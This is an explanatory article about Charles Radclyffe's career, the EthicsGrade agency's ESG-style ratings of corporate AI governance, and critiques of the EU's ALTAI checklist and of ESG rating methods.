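# Charles Radclyffe and ESG-style ratings of corporate AI governance

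## Who Charles Radclyffe is and why he started EthicsGrade

Charles Radclyffe is a British technology entrepreneur. In 2020 he started EthicsGrade, an agency that graded large companies on how well they governed artificial intelligence and other digital technology. Its scorecards covered a company's governance structures, its handling of ethical and technical risk, data privacy and sustainability. When TechRound, a British start-up news site, interviewed him some time after the summer of 2021, EthicsGrade was evaluating more than 280 companies in industries such as energy, pharmaceuticals, transport and consumer goods. Radclyffe presented the firm as an ESG ratings agency with an unusual subject, and his ideas are hard to follow without some knowledge of how such agencies work.

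### What an ESG agency sells

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. A company's financial accounts show what it owns, owes and earns, but very little about whether a factory is polluting a river, a supplier uses forced labour or the board can restrain the chief executive. Any of these problems may cost shareholders a great deal later. In BRINK News' *AI Is an ESG Issue*, Radclyffe calls ESG matters "non-balance sheet risks and liabilities". In *5 Q's with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*, an interview with Grady for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, he gave a slightly wider definition that included both the effect of these matters on the company and the company's effect on them.

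Most investors can't research these questions for every company they might invest in, so they pay ESG agencies to do it. An agency collects company reports, news coverage and answers to questionnaires, turns them into scores, and sells the scores and underlying data, mainly to fund managers and pension funds. The buyers use them to pick shares, build themed funds, or decide which companies' managers to press for changes. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, was still gathering evidence about this market when it published its *Call for evidence on ESG rating providers in the EU* (2022), which included a separate questionnaire for the agencies.

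An ESG rating looks like a credit rating, but a credit rating is an opinion on only one question, whether a borrower will repay, and events eventually show whether it was right. Two credit agencies that rate the same company therefore tend to give it similar ratings. An ESG rating may combine carbon emissions, workplace injuries and board independence into a single grade, and there is no equivalent of a default to check it against. Agencies choose different issues and weigh them differently, so the same company can do well with one and badly with another. Borrowers usually pay for credit ratings, whereas ESG agencies earn much of their income from investors.

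Radclyffe overstated this contrast when he told TechRound that a credit rating stays the same whichever firm a company goes to, since agencies' ratings can differ by a notch or so. His broader point still holds. He acknowledged that the intuitive response to inconsistent ESG ratings is to standardise them, but said that EthicsGrade was instead building each client a rating based on that client's own values.

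The reason for including technology in ESG is less obvious than it is for carbon or labour. In *ACCA Data & AI*, a talk for an accountants' professional body, Radclyffe described a satellite navigation company that wanted to cut the electricity bill of its data centres. It moved the calculation of routes onto its customers' phones, including routes for other customers. The company's costs fell, and its emissions appeared to fall too. Radclyffe said total emissions rose, because a phone computes less efficiently than a supercomputer. He named no company and gave no figures, so the example only illustrates his concern that an engineering decision can have consequences an outsider would miss when reading the company's own environmental figures.

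### From computer repair to Fidelity

The details of Radclyffe's career come almost entirely from interviews and speaker biographies, and so largely from him. He studied law at Cambridge but did not practise. London Tech Week's *Charles Radclyffe* credits him with three "successful exits", meaning companies he sold, without naming them. In *If I knew then* (Pipe, 2018), he told a Bristol news site how one business began. In 2000, while living in Torquay after a gap year, he spent £50 on a newspaper advertisement offering to repair computers. He kept the business going through university and sold it after five years.

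In the same interview, Radclyffe told Pipe that he had started with too little capital, and that in those years he kept poor accounts and lost track of cash. He said his low point was a round of redundancies that followed from mistakes he was "largely to blame for".

Radclyffe's most relevant job for EthicsGrade was at BIPB, a data analytics firm now part of Keyrus. According to London Tech Week, he launched its American operations in 2010 and later became chief executive. He then moved into large financial institutions, including a senior role at the Royal Bank of Canada. The Org's *Charles Radclyffe*, a career list with dates, lists him as head of emerging technology at Deutsche Bank Labs, the bank's innovation lab in London, from April 2016 to November 2017. It also lists him as an associate partner at the consultancy Elixirr over nearly the same months, so he may well have worked at the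 bank as a consultant. In 2018 he spent six months as interim chief executive of the software company NetKernel. From 2017 he was also a visiting fellow at the University of Bristol, where he helped quantum computing researchers commercialise their work.

He was head of AI at Fidelity International, a large investment firm, from October 2018 to February 2020. Much of his case about investors draws on his roughly sixteen months there.

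### The two experiences behind the firm

Radclyffe traces EthicsGrade to a concern he had at his analytics company around 2011. He told TechRound that his clients, many of them large financial brands, were excited about making money from data, and his engineers were excited about solving the problem in front of them, but he thought some of the work was "potentially crossing what I would call a creepy line". He worried about the effect on his clients' reputations if people understood how his firm gathered and used data. He also mentioned social justice and ethical concerns, but he raised reputation first, and reputational risk is the kind of liability that does not appear on a balance sheet.

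For years Radclyffe treated technology governance as a hobby, something he wrote and spoke about but didn't expect to pay the bills. His view changed at Fidelity, where he found that raising questions of governance and ethics was like "pushing an open door" because the firm cared about its long-term reputation. Then Fidelity's investment teams began to ask him what he thought of the governance at companies whose shares they held, and that was when, he said, "the penny dropped". He reasoned that if a company has to explain to outsiders how it controls its technology, then that control belongs in the same category as a carbon target. He did not claim that the two were equally important, and called digital governance "a very early stage issue". Putting it in that category let him borrow methods from established areas of ESG instead of working everything out from first principles.

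There is reason to be cautious about Radclyffe's account. He gave it a decade after the earlier events, while running a company with something to sell, and some small details are wrong. For example, he dates the first episode by *Time* magazine's choice of Mark Zuckerberg as Person of the Year, which happened in 2010. Still, there is decent evidence that his concern about technology came before the business. In January 2018, nine months before he joined Fidelity, he discussed dubious business models and the ethics of technology on a podcast, *17. Narratives in tech ethics with Charles Radclyffe* (Byford, 2018). That July he complained to Pipe that the technology industry was making decisions about everyone's future without asking what sort of future people wanted.

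The evidence of demand from investors is weaker, since it consists of Radclyffe's recollection of questions from colleagues at one firm. His account had become stronger by March 2023, when he told Grady that investors "were craving" data. Those colleagues could ask their in-house head of AI for free, so their questions are a poor guide to how many outside firms would buy a subscription.

### February 2020

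Radclyffe told TechRound that EthicsGrade started in February 2020, the month he left Fidelity. The Org lists him as EthicsGrade's chief executive from March. Later company profiles say it was founded in 2019, possibly because planning began then, but 2020 fits better with his employment history and with IPE's *Charles Radclyffe*. That biography, for an investor conference in autumn 2021, calls him a co-founder. The other founder was Will Llewelyn.

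Radclyffe worried about the timing, but a friend argued that the pandemic would make everyone rely more on technology and so make his questions more pressing. He came to agree, pointing to the arguments over contact-tracing apps. The pandemic also changed how he ran the company. He had planned to have a city-centre office and admitted he had been "deeply suspicious" of people who worked from home, but he ended up with a team that met over Zoom, half of whom he had never seen in person. *Charles Radclyffe*, an essay he wrote in about 2021 for a publication on innovation in the west of England, describes staff spread from California to Poland and a firm "spiritually rooted" in Bristol and Bath.

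From 2020, the firm published its headline ratings openly so that journalists, academics and consumers could compare companies such as Toyota and Tesla. Radclyffe said most agencies do not do this. In 2020 he also set out his approach in a white paper and reviewed the European Commission's self-assessment checklist for trustworthy AI.

### Making the case in public

Radclyffe was a practised speaker before he started EthicsGrade. He was a contributing writer for Forbes while at Fidelity, according to CogX's *Charles Radclyffe*, and he has given two TEDx talks. One of them, in November 2017, addressed a different problem from EthicsGrade and was much more ambitious than grading listed companies on behalf of their shareholders. He told the audience to accept that machines would do most jobs, to rethink how an economy could support people without them, and to find a purpose outside employment,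 according to Tech Wire Asia's *TEDx androids must control the means of production* (2017). He wanted governments or societies to encourage automation first in essentials such as food, water and power, and an unnamed detractor called him a "tech communist".

Radclyffe also founded the podcast *Are You a Robot?*, according to *Artificial Intelligence and You*, a podcast on which he was a guest in August 2021. Demetrios Brinkmann hosted *Are You a Robot?*, and Radclyffe was a regular co-host. EthicsGrade sponsored at least one episode, the June 2022 season finale, in which Radclyffe was the guest.

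Most of his guest interviews date from 2021, soon after the European Commission proposed its AI regulation. In May he gave interviews of more than an hour each to Metacast's *How Do You Rate Big Tech* (2021) and Mind Narrative's *#008 — Charles Radclyffe* (2021). In June he appeared on The Georgian Impact Podcast's *Data and Digital Ethics in ESG* (2021), whose notes describe him as a hunter of "watermelons", companies that are green only on the outside. He was still arguing for personalised ESG data in FF News' *The FF Salon at Sibos 2022 with Charles Radclyffe, Ethics Grade*, recorded at the Sibos banking conference. The conversation with Grady followed in 2023.

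### What became of EthicsGrade

Grady's interview lists Amsterdam as the firm's headquarters. This may be because EthicsGrade had joined a start-up programme run by Techstars and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO the year before. It had already been through programmes in Luxembourg and at Nasdaq.

By then the ratings business had run into trouble. EthicsGrade rated companies from public information first and then invited them to add private information through a survey platform, InsideView. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial data, at one point reported around 3,000 rated companies, all on public data. But the firm was "struggling to gain traction" in getting non-public data, according to TechRound's *15. EthicsGrade*, a profile written in the company's own voice. When its staff asked chief sustainability officers, the executives who handle ESG reporting, how to design a better survey,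 they said they did not want another survey of any kind. That feedback was unanimous, according to TechRound's *41. EthicsAnswer*. Tess Buckley, an AI ethicist at the firm, explained in A-Team Insight's *EthicsAnswer Creates ESG-Trained AI to Ease Disclosure Pain* that a single request might take two days, and the next would be waiting when it was done.

This is the company's own explanation for changing its business, and a lack of paying investors would have led to much the same result. But other raters have been trimming their questionnaires. *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), an industry review by the sustainability consultancy ERM, reports that CDP, which runs a large environmental disclosure system, merged three questionnaires into one in 2024. JUST Capital, an American rater, cut its data points from 236 to 85 a year later. The complaint about overload is therefore believable, although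 those cuts came after EthicsGrade had changed course.

The software EthicsGrade built to make its own survey less painful turned out to be its more saleable product. For each company, the software picked the 60 most relevant of 300 questions and filled in predicted answers for staff to check. EthicsGrade turned this into a general tool for completing other people's ESG surveys, first called MagicAnswer and then, it seems, EthicsAnswer. A user uploaded a questionnaire, and a language model drafted the replies with page references to the evidence.

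EthicsGrade had set out to examine companies for investors, but its successor worked for the companies under examination. The TechRound profiles describe this as a new way to pursue the original mission, which is generous. Buckley said that the tool could draw only on what a company had already published or chose to upload. It could make disclosure quicker and perhaps more accurate, but companies could still withhold information from their investors.

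The ESG element has since shrunk further. The Org's later profile, *Charles Radclyffe*, lists him as chief executive of EA, whose software fills in corporate documents automatically, and includes EthicsGrade among his previous roles. EA's product is called EasyAutofill. SourceForge's *EasyAutofill* describes a British company, founded in 2020, that handles tenders and due diligence questionnaires as well as ESG disclosures. By June 2026, G2's *EasyAutofill Reviews* described the product as software for winning bids and tenders. Neither SourceForge nor The Org links EA to EthicsAnswer by name, but the initials, founding year and function match, so it is very probably the same business. Radclyffe has evidently moved on from rating companies, though none of these accounts reports that EthicsGrade Limited, the legal name BRINK News gives, has closed.

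## What Radclyffe thinks can be measured

A company can report its carbon emissions in tonnes, but it has no comparable unit for whether it uses AI well, partly because people disagree about what that means. Radclyffe therefore leaves the disagreement to the company and its stakeholders, the people its conduct affects, and scores how the company deals with it. He told BRINK News that he was trying to show how well organisations match their stakeholders' values and how well they act on what they say is important.

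### Ethics, law and safety

In January 2020, a month before EthicsGrade started, Radclyffe and Richard Nodell published *Ethical by Design*, a white paper on measuring and managing digital ethics in large companies. They separated ethics from legal compliance and from risk and safety. Their example is software that scans CVs. Preventing bias against some applicants is a question of risk. Whether a company should use such software at all is an ethical question, which remains even if the software is lawful and works as intended.

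By this division, Amazon's trouble with its recruitment software was a failure of risk management. The company realised by 2015 that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*). Fixing the bias would not have settled whether software should sift applicants.

Radclyffe kept to this broad idea of ethics in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), a later paper with Mafalda Ribeiro and Robert Wortham of the University of Bath. They describe a social network that obeys the law, has good controls against bias and makes a lot of money, but traps its users in a content bubble that damages their mental health or relationships. A narrow definition of ethics would allow the company to call this product ethical, which they regard as a danger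 in itself.

The line between risk and ethics is less clear than the CV example suggests. One employer may want men and women to get interviews at the same rate. Another may want equally qualified men and women to have the same chance, which can produce different rates. Choosing between these is a value judgment, and someone has to make it before an engineer can remove the "bias". Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, ran into this problem with the European Commission's checklist, which required them to define fairness but proposed no definitions.

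### The maturity matrix

Someone in the company also has to make the ethical decisions. Radclyffe and Nodell name four ways to organise this: a board, a council, champions and a network. An outsider can at least ask whether a company has such an arrangement and what powers the arrangement carries, even if people can't agree on whether the resulting decisions are right.

Their maturity matrix takes the same approach further, giving a company from zero to five stars on each of seven criteria. The stars depend partly on the company's market. In one of the paper's examples, a Scottish start-up can have five stars on a criterion, but at most four once it sells across the UK. A company can therefore lose a star by growing, even if its practices haven't got worse. That seems right in principle, since arrangements that suit a firm with customers in one country may not suit one whose technology affects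 people in four. Five stars is also a very different achievement for a small local business than for a multinational.

The white paper has no rule for combining the seven scores, and the choice of rule can matter more than the scores. Suppose company A has five stars on four criteria and one star on the other three, while company B has three stars on everything. Company A ranks higher if the scores are averaged, but company B ranks higher if each company is judged by its lowest score.

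| How to combine the seven scores | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion counts equally | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| A's four strong criteria count double | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| A's three weak criteria count double | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| The lowest score decides | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Company A comes out ahead if all criteria have equal weight and behind if its weak criteria count double, even though the stars are the same. Letting the lowest score decide would appeal to anyone who thinks strengths elsewhere can't make up for a serious gap, though it may seem harsh. Leaving the weights open fits Radclyffe's later plan to build ratings around each client's values, but two clients could then look at the same stars and disagree about which company is better governed.

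### Good process, bad decision

The main objection to the matrix is that it scores how a company reaches its decisions and ignores what it decides. Two firms that think carefully about whether to give a chatbot a gender can score equally well even if they reach opposite decisions. Someone who believes that gendered chatbots reinforce stereotypes couldn't tell from the star ratings which firm had chosen to use one.

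Scoring process still has some merit, because a technology's harm may take years to appear and investors need a view before then. Financial auditors also examine a company's controls without judging its strategy, but they can check results directly too, such as how much cash the company holds.

Radclyffe and Nodell reply that a firm at the top level of the matrix is unlikely to build something its stakeholders would find abhorrent. Testing this prediction would require scores for many companies and a record of what each went on to build. The matrix was new, so no such record existed. The prediction is plausible for products that provoke immediate outrage, because a company that consults people widely should hear about it in time. It is much less convincing for the social network in the 2023 paper, because users may like the feed that is harming them and would tell the company they like it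 if asked.

Much also depends on who counts as a stakeholder. A company could listen closely to its customers, staff and investors and still build something abhorrent to people it never thought to consult. Even if it consulted perfectly, it would still have to decide whose objections to override.

### Cases instead of a code

If companies followed Radclyffe's later advice, outsiders would have more to look at. He told BRINK News that a single code of conduct is "not particularly helpful" and is usually where companies start to drift into ethics-washing, by which he meant ethical claims that change little. In his account, companies write principles for the whole organisation, and especially for the engineers. When the engineers then get something wrong, the principles make the headlines more embarrassing.

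He recommended that a company start by identifying its stakeholders, then find out what each group cares about most and look for conflicts between them. When it decides a difficult case, it should write down the decision and the reasons.

Radclyffe's example is an international company considering facial recognition to let staff into the office without a swipe card. He thought that nobody in China would be bothered by this, but that it would be controversial in Germany. After hearing the objections, the company may decide that the convenience does not justify the loss of privacy, and reject the system. If it later considers the same technology for guarding the perimeter of its factories, it may decide that security outweighs privacy, and go ahead. Engineers can then use the reasoning behind these two decisions to work out a third. Radclyffe thought that five or ten such cases would be enough,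 and compared them to case law.

This is mostly good advice. People often find it easier to extend an example to a new case than to apply a word like "fairness", and a company that has to explain a refusal will probably think harder about it. But the remark about China is an odd start, because it assumes what a whole country's employees think, and the method is supposed to begin by asking them.

The comparison with case law also leaves out the courts. Suppose the factory's security camera could record when each employee arrives for work. One precedent allows facial recognition at the perimeter, and the other forbids it for letting staff through the door. To decide which applies, an engineer would have to go back to the reasons behind both decisions, which means working from principles again. When a judge misreads a precedent, a higher court can correct the mistake. A company would need someone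 to do the same for its engineers, or they would gradually build up their own case law. Radclyffe's example was hypothetical, and he did not name a company that had tried the method.

Published cases would help somewhat with the chatbot problem, because an investor could read the two firms' opposite decisions and prefer one. But a score for having well-reasoned cases would still be the same for both firms.

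### The Commission's checklist

Radclyffe's most detailed work on measurement concerns somebody else's tool. In July 2020 the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members from universities, industry and politics, published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI. It grew out of guidelines from 2019 in which the group said that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, much the same division as in *Ethical by Design*. The guidelines set seven requirements:

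- human control over the system
- security, safety and reliability
- protection and careful handling of data
- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

The group tested the guidelines with more than 350 stakeholders before it finalized the list. A team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork then turned the list into a website.

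A company uses ALTAI to assess one of its own AI systems. It answers questions under each requirement, some by multiple choice and some in writing. The questions include whether there is a "stop" button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, whether the company can trace which data led to a decision, and whether users know they are dealing with a machine. The requirement on security, safety and reliability has the most questions. At the end, the site lists recommended improvements and draws a spider diagram, a chart with one spoke for each requirement.

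Companies had been publishing AI principles for years, often without doing anything more. Radclyffe and colleagues were enthusiastic about ALTAI because it concerns procedures that someone has to put in place. They also praised its breadth and said its recommendations would help companies that did not know where to start.

They were particularly pleased that the experts had turned an inherently subjective matter into a number, and they called ALTAI an objective tool. That is too generous, because the number comes from a company's answers about itself and, as they point out, the site does not explain how much each question contributes or what it does with the written answers. ALTAI has a rule for combining answers, which the maturity matrix lacked, but its users can't see or challenge it. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (2024), a research review, more usefully distinguishes technical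 requirements such as robustness, which can often rely on established metrics and tests, from human-centred ones, which need assessments that allow for ethical, legal and cultural factors.

### Why the reviewers wanted ratings

Most of the weaknesses that Radclyffe and colleagues found in ALTAI come from its use of one standard for everybody. It holds a start-up to the same expectations as a multinational with a large compliance department, and a firm trying out AI for the first time to the same expectations as a technology giant whose business depends on it. The smaller or less experienced firm may score badly even though its governance is appropriate to what it is doing, and it will then be reluctant to publish the result. ALTAI also takes no account of risk, although software that allocates seats on an aeroplane needs far less control than software that helps to fly it.

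These allowances can conflict. A five-person company building flight-control software is small and inexperienced, but passengers would not want it marked leniently. The reviewers say that an assessment should include risk, but they don't say what should happen when risk conflicts with an allowance for size. Giving risk priority would be sensible.

The reviewers next criticized how ALTAI handles the fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines whether an activity might infringe rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For an AI system, it would cover discrimination, harm to children, data protection, and freedoms such as expression and peaceful protest. ALTAI's users are supposed to complete one before they begin, but the tool neither includes nor scores it, so a system could fail the rights assessment and still score well on ALTAI's spider diagram. The reviewers rightly called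 this an urgent oversight.

They also objected that companies assess themselves. Self-assessment is cheap and easy to start, but an independent assessor has less reason to be lenient and may notice things that insiders miss. Finally, a company can't see how it compares with its peers. The reviewers thought credit ratings, academic grades and car safety schemes succeeded because they allow this comparison, which shows managers how urgently they need to act. An outside rating would deal with both problems. It could also take account of a company's size, industry and location, direct regulators to the worst cases and give the public something simple to look at. The reviewers recommended developing ratings alongside auditing.

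The case for outside assessment is strong, but the argument from car safety is weaker than it looks. Car safety ratings are based on crash tests, so buyers can compare two models on results relevant to surviving a crash. Without such a test, comparing companies with their peers only shows which is ahead, and the best company in an industry will get a flattering grade even if they all govern their AI badly.

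The reviewers also argued that ALTAI could "de-risk" a company. If its AI fails after a poor score, the company can say that it knew about the weakness and was working on it, and if the AI fails after a good score, it can say that it did everything anyone could reasonably expect. These defences don't help anyone else affected by the failure. The first may not help the company either, because a record that it knew about a fault before releasing a product is more often useful to the people suing it.

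The review appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it is a conceptual analysis, and Radclyffe and his co-authors did not try ALTAI or their proposed ratings on any company. Radclyffe was then running a ratings firm, EthicsGrade, but the paper lists his affiliation as the University of Bristol, and its main text recommends ratings without mentioning the firm. The paper does report a public research grant for Ribeiro. Radclyffe's commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the inference that companies need ratings because they should not assess themselves, since auditors or regulators could also assess them. It doesn't make the criticisms of ALTAI wrong, and most of those are easy to check.

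### ALTAI in use

In the most informative trial, which predates the review, Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to a prototype that brakes automatically when it detects a pedestrian, as if a fictional parts supplier were developing it. Two of the team drafted the answers, two others helped revise them with ethics in mind, and industry engineers checked the result.

Most of the questions suited the project. The team set aside several about interaction with users, because a driver deals with the whole car, not with one braking component. It also set aside every question about society and the environment, because these were too large for a supplier to tackle alone. Many of the accountability questions repeated earlier ones. The team wanted different versions of ALTAI for different industries and stages of development, which supports the later complaint about a single standard. But the team's experience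 counts against the reviewers' praise for breadth, since a question that a company can't sensibly answer adds nothing to the assessment.

A more recent trial casts doubt on the recommendations. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025), a team with business and technical backgrounds used the ALTAI website to assess a voice assistant for industry. The system scored lowest on human oversight and societal well-being, yet the site recommended no improvements for either. The team suspected limitations in ALTAI itself. Stahl and Leach (2023), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, also tested ALTAI on research, in this case the use of AI in computer-based study of the brain. These small trials by researchers are a fair test of the questions, but not of whether ordinary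 companies will use ALTAI or behave better if they do.

McCormack and Bendechache's *Ethical AI Governance* found that evaluations of trustworthy AI still depended mainly on self-assessment. Papademas and colleagues tried to make the process less subjective by using PageRank, the method that ranks web pages by the links between them. They treat ALTAI's requirements and the parts of an AI system as a network, and calculate how trust spreads through it. However, people must still use their judgement before the calculation, to decide how the parts depend on each other and, in one version of the method, to choose which parts to trust at the outset.

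European law has gone part of the way towards outside assessment. ALTAI remains voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 draws on the same guidelines, as Ferrario (2026) explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that are not part of an already regulated product, this means either an internal check or an assessment by an independent body, so some companies will still assess themselves, though now against legal requirements.

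Article 27 of the Act also makes the fundamental rights assessment compulsory for public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must carry it out before they first use a high-risk system and notify a regulator of the results. Most other private companies have no such duty. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest, so it may not apply yet.

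## How EthicsGrade graded companies

EthicsGrade assessed companies from the outside and let anyone compare them with their peers, two things that Radclyffe and his co-authors found missing from ALTAI. The difficulty was finding out, without inside access, how a company governs its technology.

### From public documents to a score

In 2021 EthicsGrade graded companies mostly by hand. Radclyffe told The Georgian Impact Podcast that it had 171 questions about each of 232 companies, and that an analyst took about a day to rate a company, which is less than three minutes a question. He kept the process manual so that he could later train software on the analysts' answers. He hoped an analyst could then rate seven companies a day, and thought that any more would put quality in doubt. At seven a day, an analyst would have about 24 seconds a question, enough to glance at the software's answer but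 not to research one.

EthicsGrade later automated its data collection, according to A-Team Insight's *EthicsGrade Measures the ESG Risks of ESG Technology*, using software to scrape public ESG data and pick out whatever concerned technology. When EthicsGrade then asked a company for private information, it sent only the 20 or so questions it considered most material to that company. Radclyffe said this got "a very good response rate", which is hard to reconcile with the firm's later complaint that it struggled to get non-public data.

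Visitors to EthicsGrade's website helped decide which issues were material. They could read the company reports for free if they filled in a short questionnaire about their relationship with the company. One question was whether they cared more about bees or dolphins. The questionnaire was an easy way to ask people about their values, but those who look up ESG reports are unlikely to be typical of the people a company affects. Most users of a dating app, for instance, would never see it.

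EthicsGrade gave each company a score out of 100 and a letter grade. By 2022 the scorecards also had a category for public policy. According to company summaries that EthicsGrade released in 2023, analysts looked for an AI ethics board with a clear membership, a simple way to raise concerns with it, and a body that could veto a project on ethical grounds. They also checked whether the company consulted unions about its automation plans. As in the maturity matrix, most of these criteria concerned the company's arrangements rather than how its AI behaved.

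### What the letters meant

An A required a score of more than 80, which 4.4% of companies reached in an early analysis by Tech Monitor, a technology news site. The boundaries for EthicsGrade's other grades don't seem to be available now, but the grades it released fit ten-point bands.

| Score | Probable grade | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | A | Microsoft 82.80, Deutsche Telekom 82.68, Cisco 80.17 |
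| 70 to 80 | B | Merck Group 77.79, Sony 76.70 |
| 60 to 70 | C | Apple 65.49 |
| 50 to 60 | D | Wells Fargo 59.22, HSBC 56.52 |
| 40 to 50 | R | Gazprom 45.54 |
| Under 40 | NR (not rated) | TikTok 32.03, Grindr 31.76 |

Most of these figures come from a 2022 round of 330 companies, described in TechRound's *Quarterly digital governance ratings revealed for global companies*. The article gives the average score as 50.61 and calls it a C, but it also lists the Russian oil company Rosneft as a D with 56.66, so the C is probably a mistake for a D.

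TechRound reported that EthicsGrade gave a company an R when it lacked confidence that the company's governance of technology deserved a grade. The company might be young, or it might have only just started to use AI. If neither was true, EthicsGrade took the R as a sign of unsophisticated governance. In another 2022 round, 90 of 302 companies received an R, while 89 got a C or better.

A promising start-up and a careless multinational could therefore get the same letter, although an investor would want to treat them very differently. Radclyffe made this worse by saying that companies with an R tended to be "defensive" when challenged about their governance. The published examples also suggest that R was just the band between D and NR. If so, EthicsGrade used one scale for both how good a company's governance was and how much EthicsGrade knew about it.

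### When the website disappears

The scores depended on what analysts could find online. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EthicsGrade's analysts could no longer open the websites of three Russian companies. Gazprom's score fell from 45.54 to 1.20, Rosneft's from 56.66 to 16.34, and that of VK, an internet company, from 57.07 to 44.03. TechRound acknowledged that the companies had probably not changed how they governed their technology. Almost all of Gazprom's score must have come from its own website.

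EthicsGrade treated missing evidence as evidence of bad governance, and Radclyffe told investors to see "red flags" at unrated companies. EthicsGrade could instead have kept the old scores and marked them as out of date.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale elsewhere. British Airways dropped from R to NR because a link to its information on workers' rights had expired. Alibaba Cloud dropped from D to R after it removed information about retraining staff and about diversity in its AI team. That was a better reason for a downgrade, since a company that withdraws a commitment may have abandoned it. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, rose from D to B after publishing white papers on security and privacy. Researchers had earlier found it collecting users' data without consent, so the papers may reflect a real change, but good documents would have raised the grade even without one.

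The differences between industries are open to the same doubt. In Tech Monitor's analysis, biotechnology companies averaged 68.4 and energy companies 42, and established carmakers scored higher than Tesla. Radclyffe attributed this to pharmaceutical companies' professional rigour and to incumbents' more mature attitude to risk. He may well be right, but heavily regulated companies also have more practice at writing down and publishing their procedures.

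### From 300 companies to 3,600

Coverage grew from 232 companies in 2021 to more than 280 and then to 330 in 2022. Some of these were parts of larger groups. A Tech Monitor analysis from about early 2022 counts Microsoft's cloud, hardware, Teams and Skype divisions separately. The total then jumped to about 3,000, and by 2023 EthicsGrade claimed a "universe" of 3,600.

Analysts researched about 300 of the roughly 3,600 companies EthicsGrade graded, according to Finextra's *EthicsGrade utilises ChatGPT to firm up ESG ratings* (2023), a press release from EthicsGrade. EthicsGrade did not explain how it had assessed the rest, but Radclyffe mentioned "our existing predictive technology" in the release, so software probably estimated most of their grades. An investor would need to know whether they were buying a grade based on a day's research or on a prediction.

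EthicsGrade could have tested the software's predictions by withholding the analysts' grades for some of the 300 companies from the software and measuring how often its predictions matched them. It may have done this privately, but no published error rate seems to be available.

According to the press release, GPT, OpenAI's language model, would help extract information from company websites and long documents and produce scores and written explanations. The system went live in April 2023 for the roughly 300 companies that analysts had covered, and EthicsGrade planned to extend it to all 3,600 by the end of the year. Radclyffe acknowledged the irony of using AI to rate AI governance. He said that people would play a significant part in checking the results, but did not say how many summaries a person would read.

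The sample summaries are carefully worded to say that EthicsGrade had not found a practice, but a reader could easily conclude that the company did not have it. For example, EthicsGrade found no evidence that Wells Fargo's data team used outside lawyers for advice on data risks. A bank of that size almost certainly takes such advice and has little reason to publicize it.

The weights behind the scores also don't seem to be public now, though EthicsGrade may once have published them or shown them to clients. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a missing ethics board lowered a company's score by one point or ten. Radclyffe and colleagues made the same complaint about ALTAI, and it applies at least as well to a rating that investors paid for. Other raters now publish more. EcoVadis (2026), which rates companies on sustainability, has published a 22-page document on one of its rating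 products, with sections on scoring, data sources and data quality.

### Why agencies disagree

Publishing a method in full would not stop ESG agencies from disagreeing about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the best-known study of this disagreement, compared six large agencies' ratings of 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average for governance alone was only 0.30, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

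Radclyffe quoted an average of 0.61, which MIT Sloan reported from an earlier version of the study that covered five agencies. The published figure supports his point slightly better.

The researchers also worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and gave each company a score from each agency in each category. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores, and found that a simple weighted sum could reproduce the final ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

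- 56% came from measurement: agencies judged the same issue in different ways, for example by looking at staff turnover or at labour court cases.
- 38% came from scope: an agency covered issues that another left out.
- 6% came from weights: agencies gave the same issue different importance.

Part of the measurement problem was that an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. The researchers call this a rater effect. EthicsGrade may have been prone to it as well, particularly if the same analyst answered all 171 questions about a company in a day.

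### Radclyffe's answer: a rating for each client

Radclyffe compared an ESG rating to a ready-made cake. Fund managers buy several, try to separate them into ingredients, and then bake their own. He called the denial that raters bring their own views to the work "the big fraud" in the industry. He included himself among those raters, saying that anyone who bought EthicsGrade's data was buying "Charles Radclyffe's view of the world". His personalised ratings were meant to let clients apply their own views instead.

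This is unusually candid, and others have reached similar conclusions. *Measuring ESG Risk in Supply Networks* (2026) argues that a single score involves many value judgements with no clear answer, and that a useful tool should allow for different opinions. *Making ESG Real* (2022), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends fitting ESG portfolios to each client's values, though it adds that this would still put shareholders' returns ahead of protecting stakeholders. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose the alternative of standardising the ratings, because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

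Personalisation lets clients choose the weights, which are the smallest source of disagreement between ratings. Clients can also drop issues they don't care about, which deals with some of the difference in scope, but personalisation does little about measurement. Suppose a company scores 80 on privacy and 40 on sustainability. A client who gives privacy three-quarters of the weight will see a 70, and one who gives sustainability three-quarters will see a 50. That difference is legitimate because it reflects the clients' values. But if the analyst has misread the privacy policy and the right privacy score is 60, the clients should have seen 55 and 45, and that error has nothing to do with their values.

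The percentages come from six large agencies, so they may not hold for EthicsGrade. The choice of measure can also reflect values, since someone who cares about workers' legal rights may prefer court cases to staff turnover. Even so, more of the disagreement is about what companies are doing than Radclyffe's answer implies.

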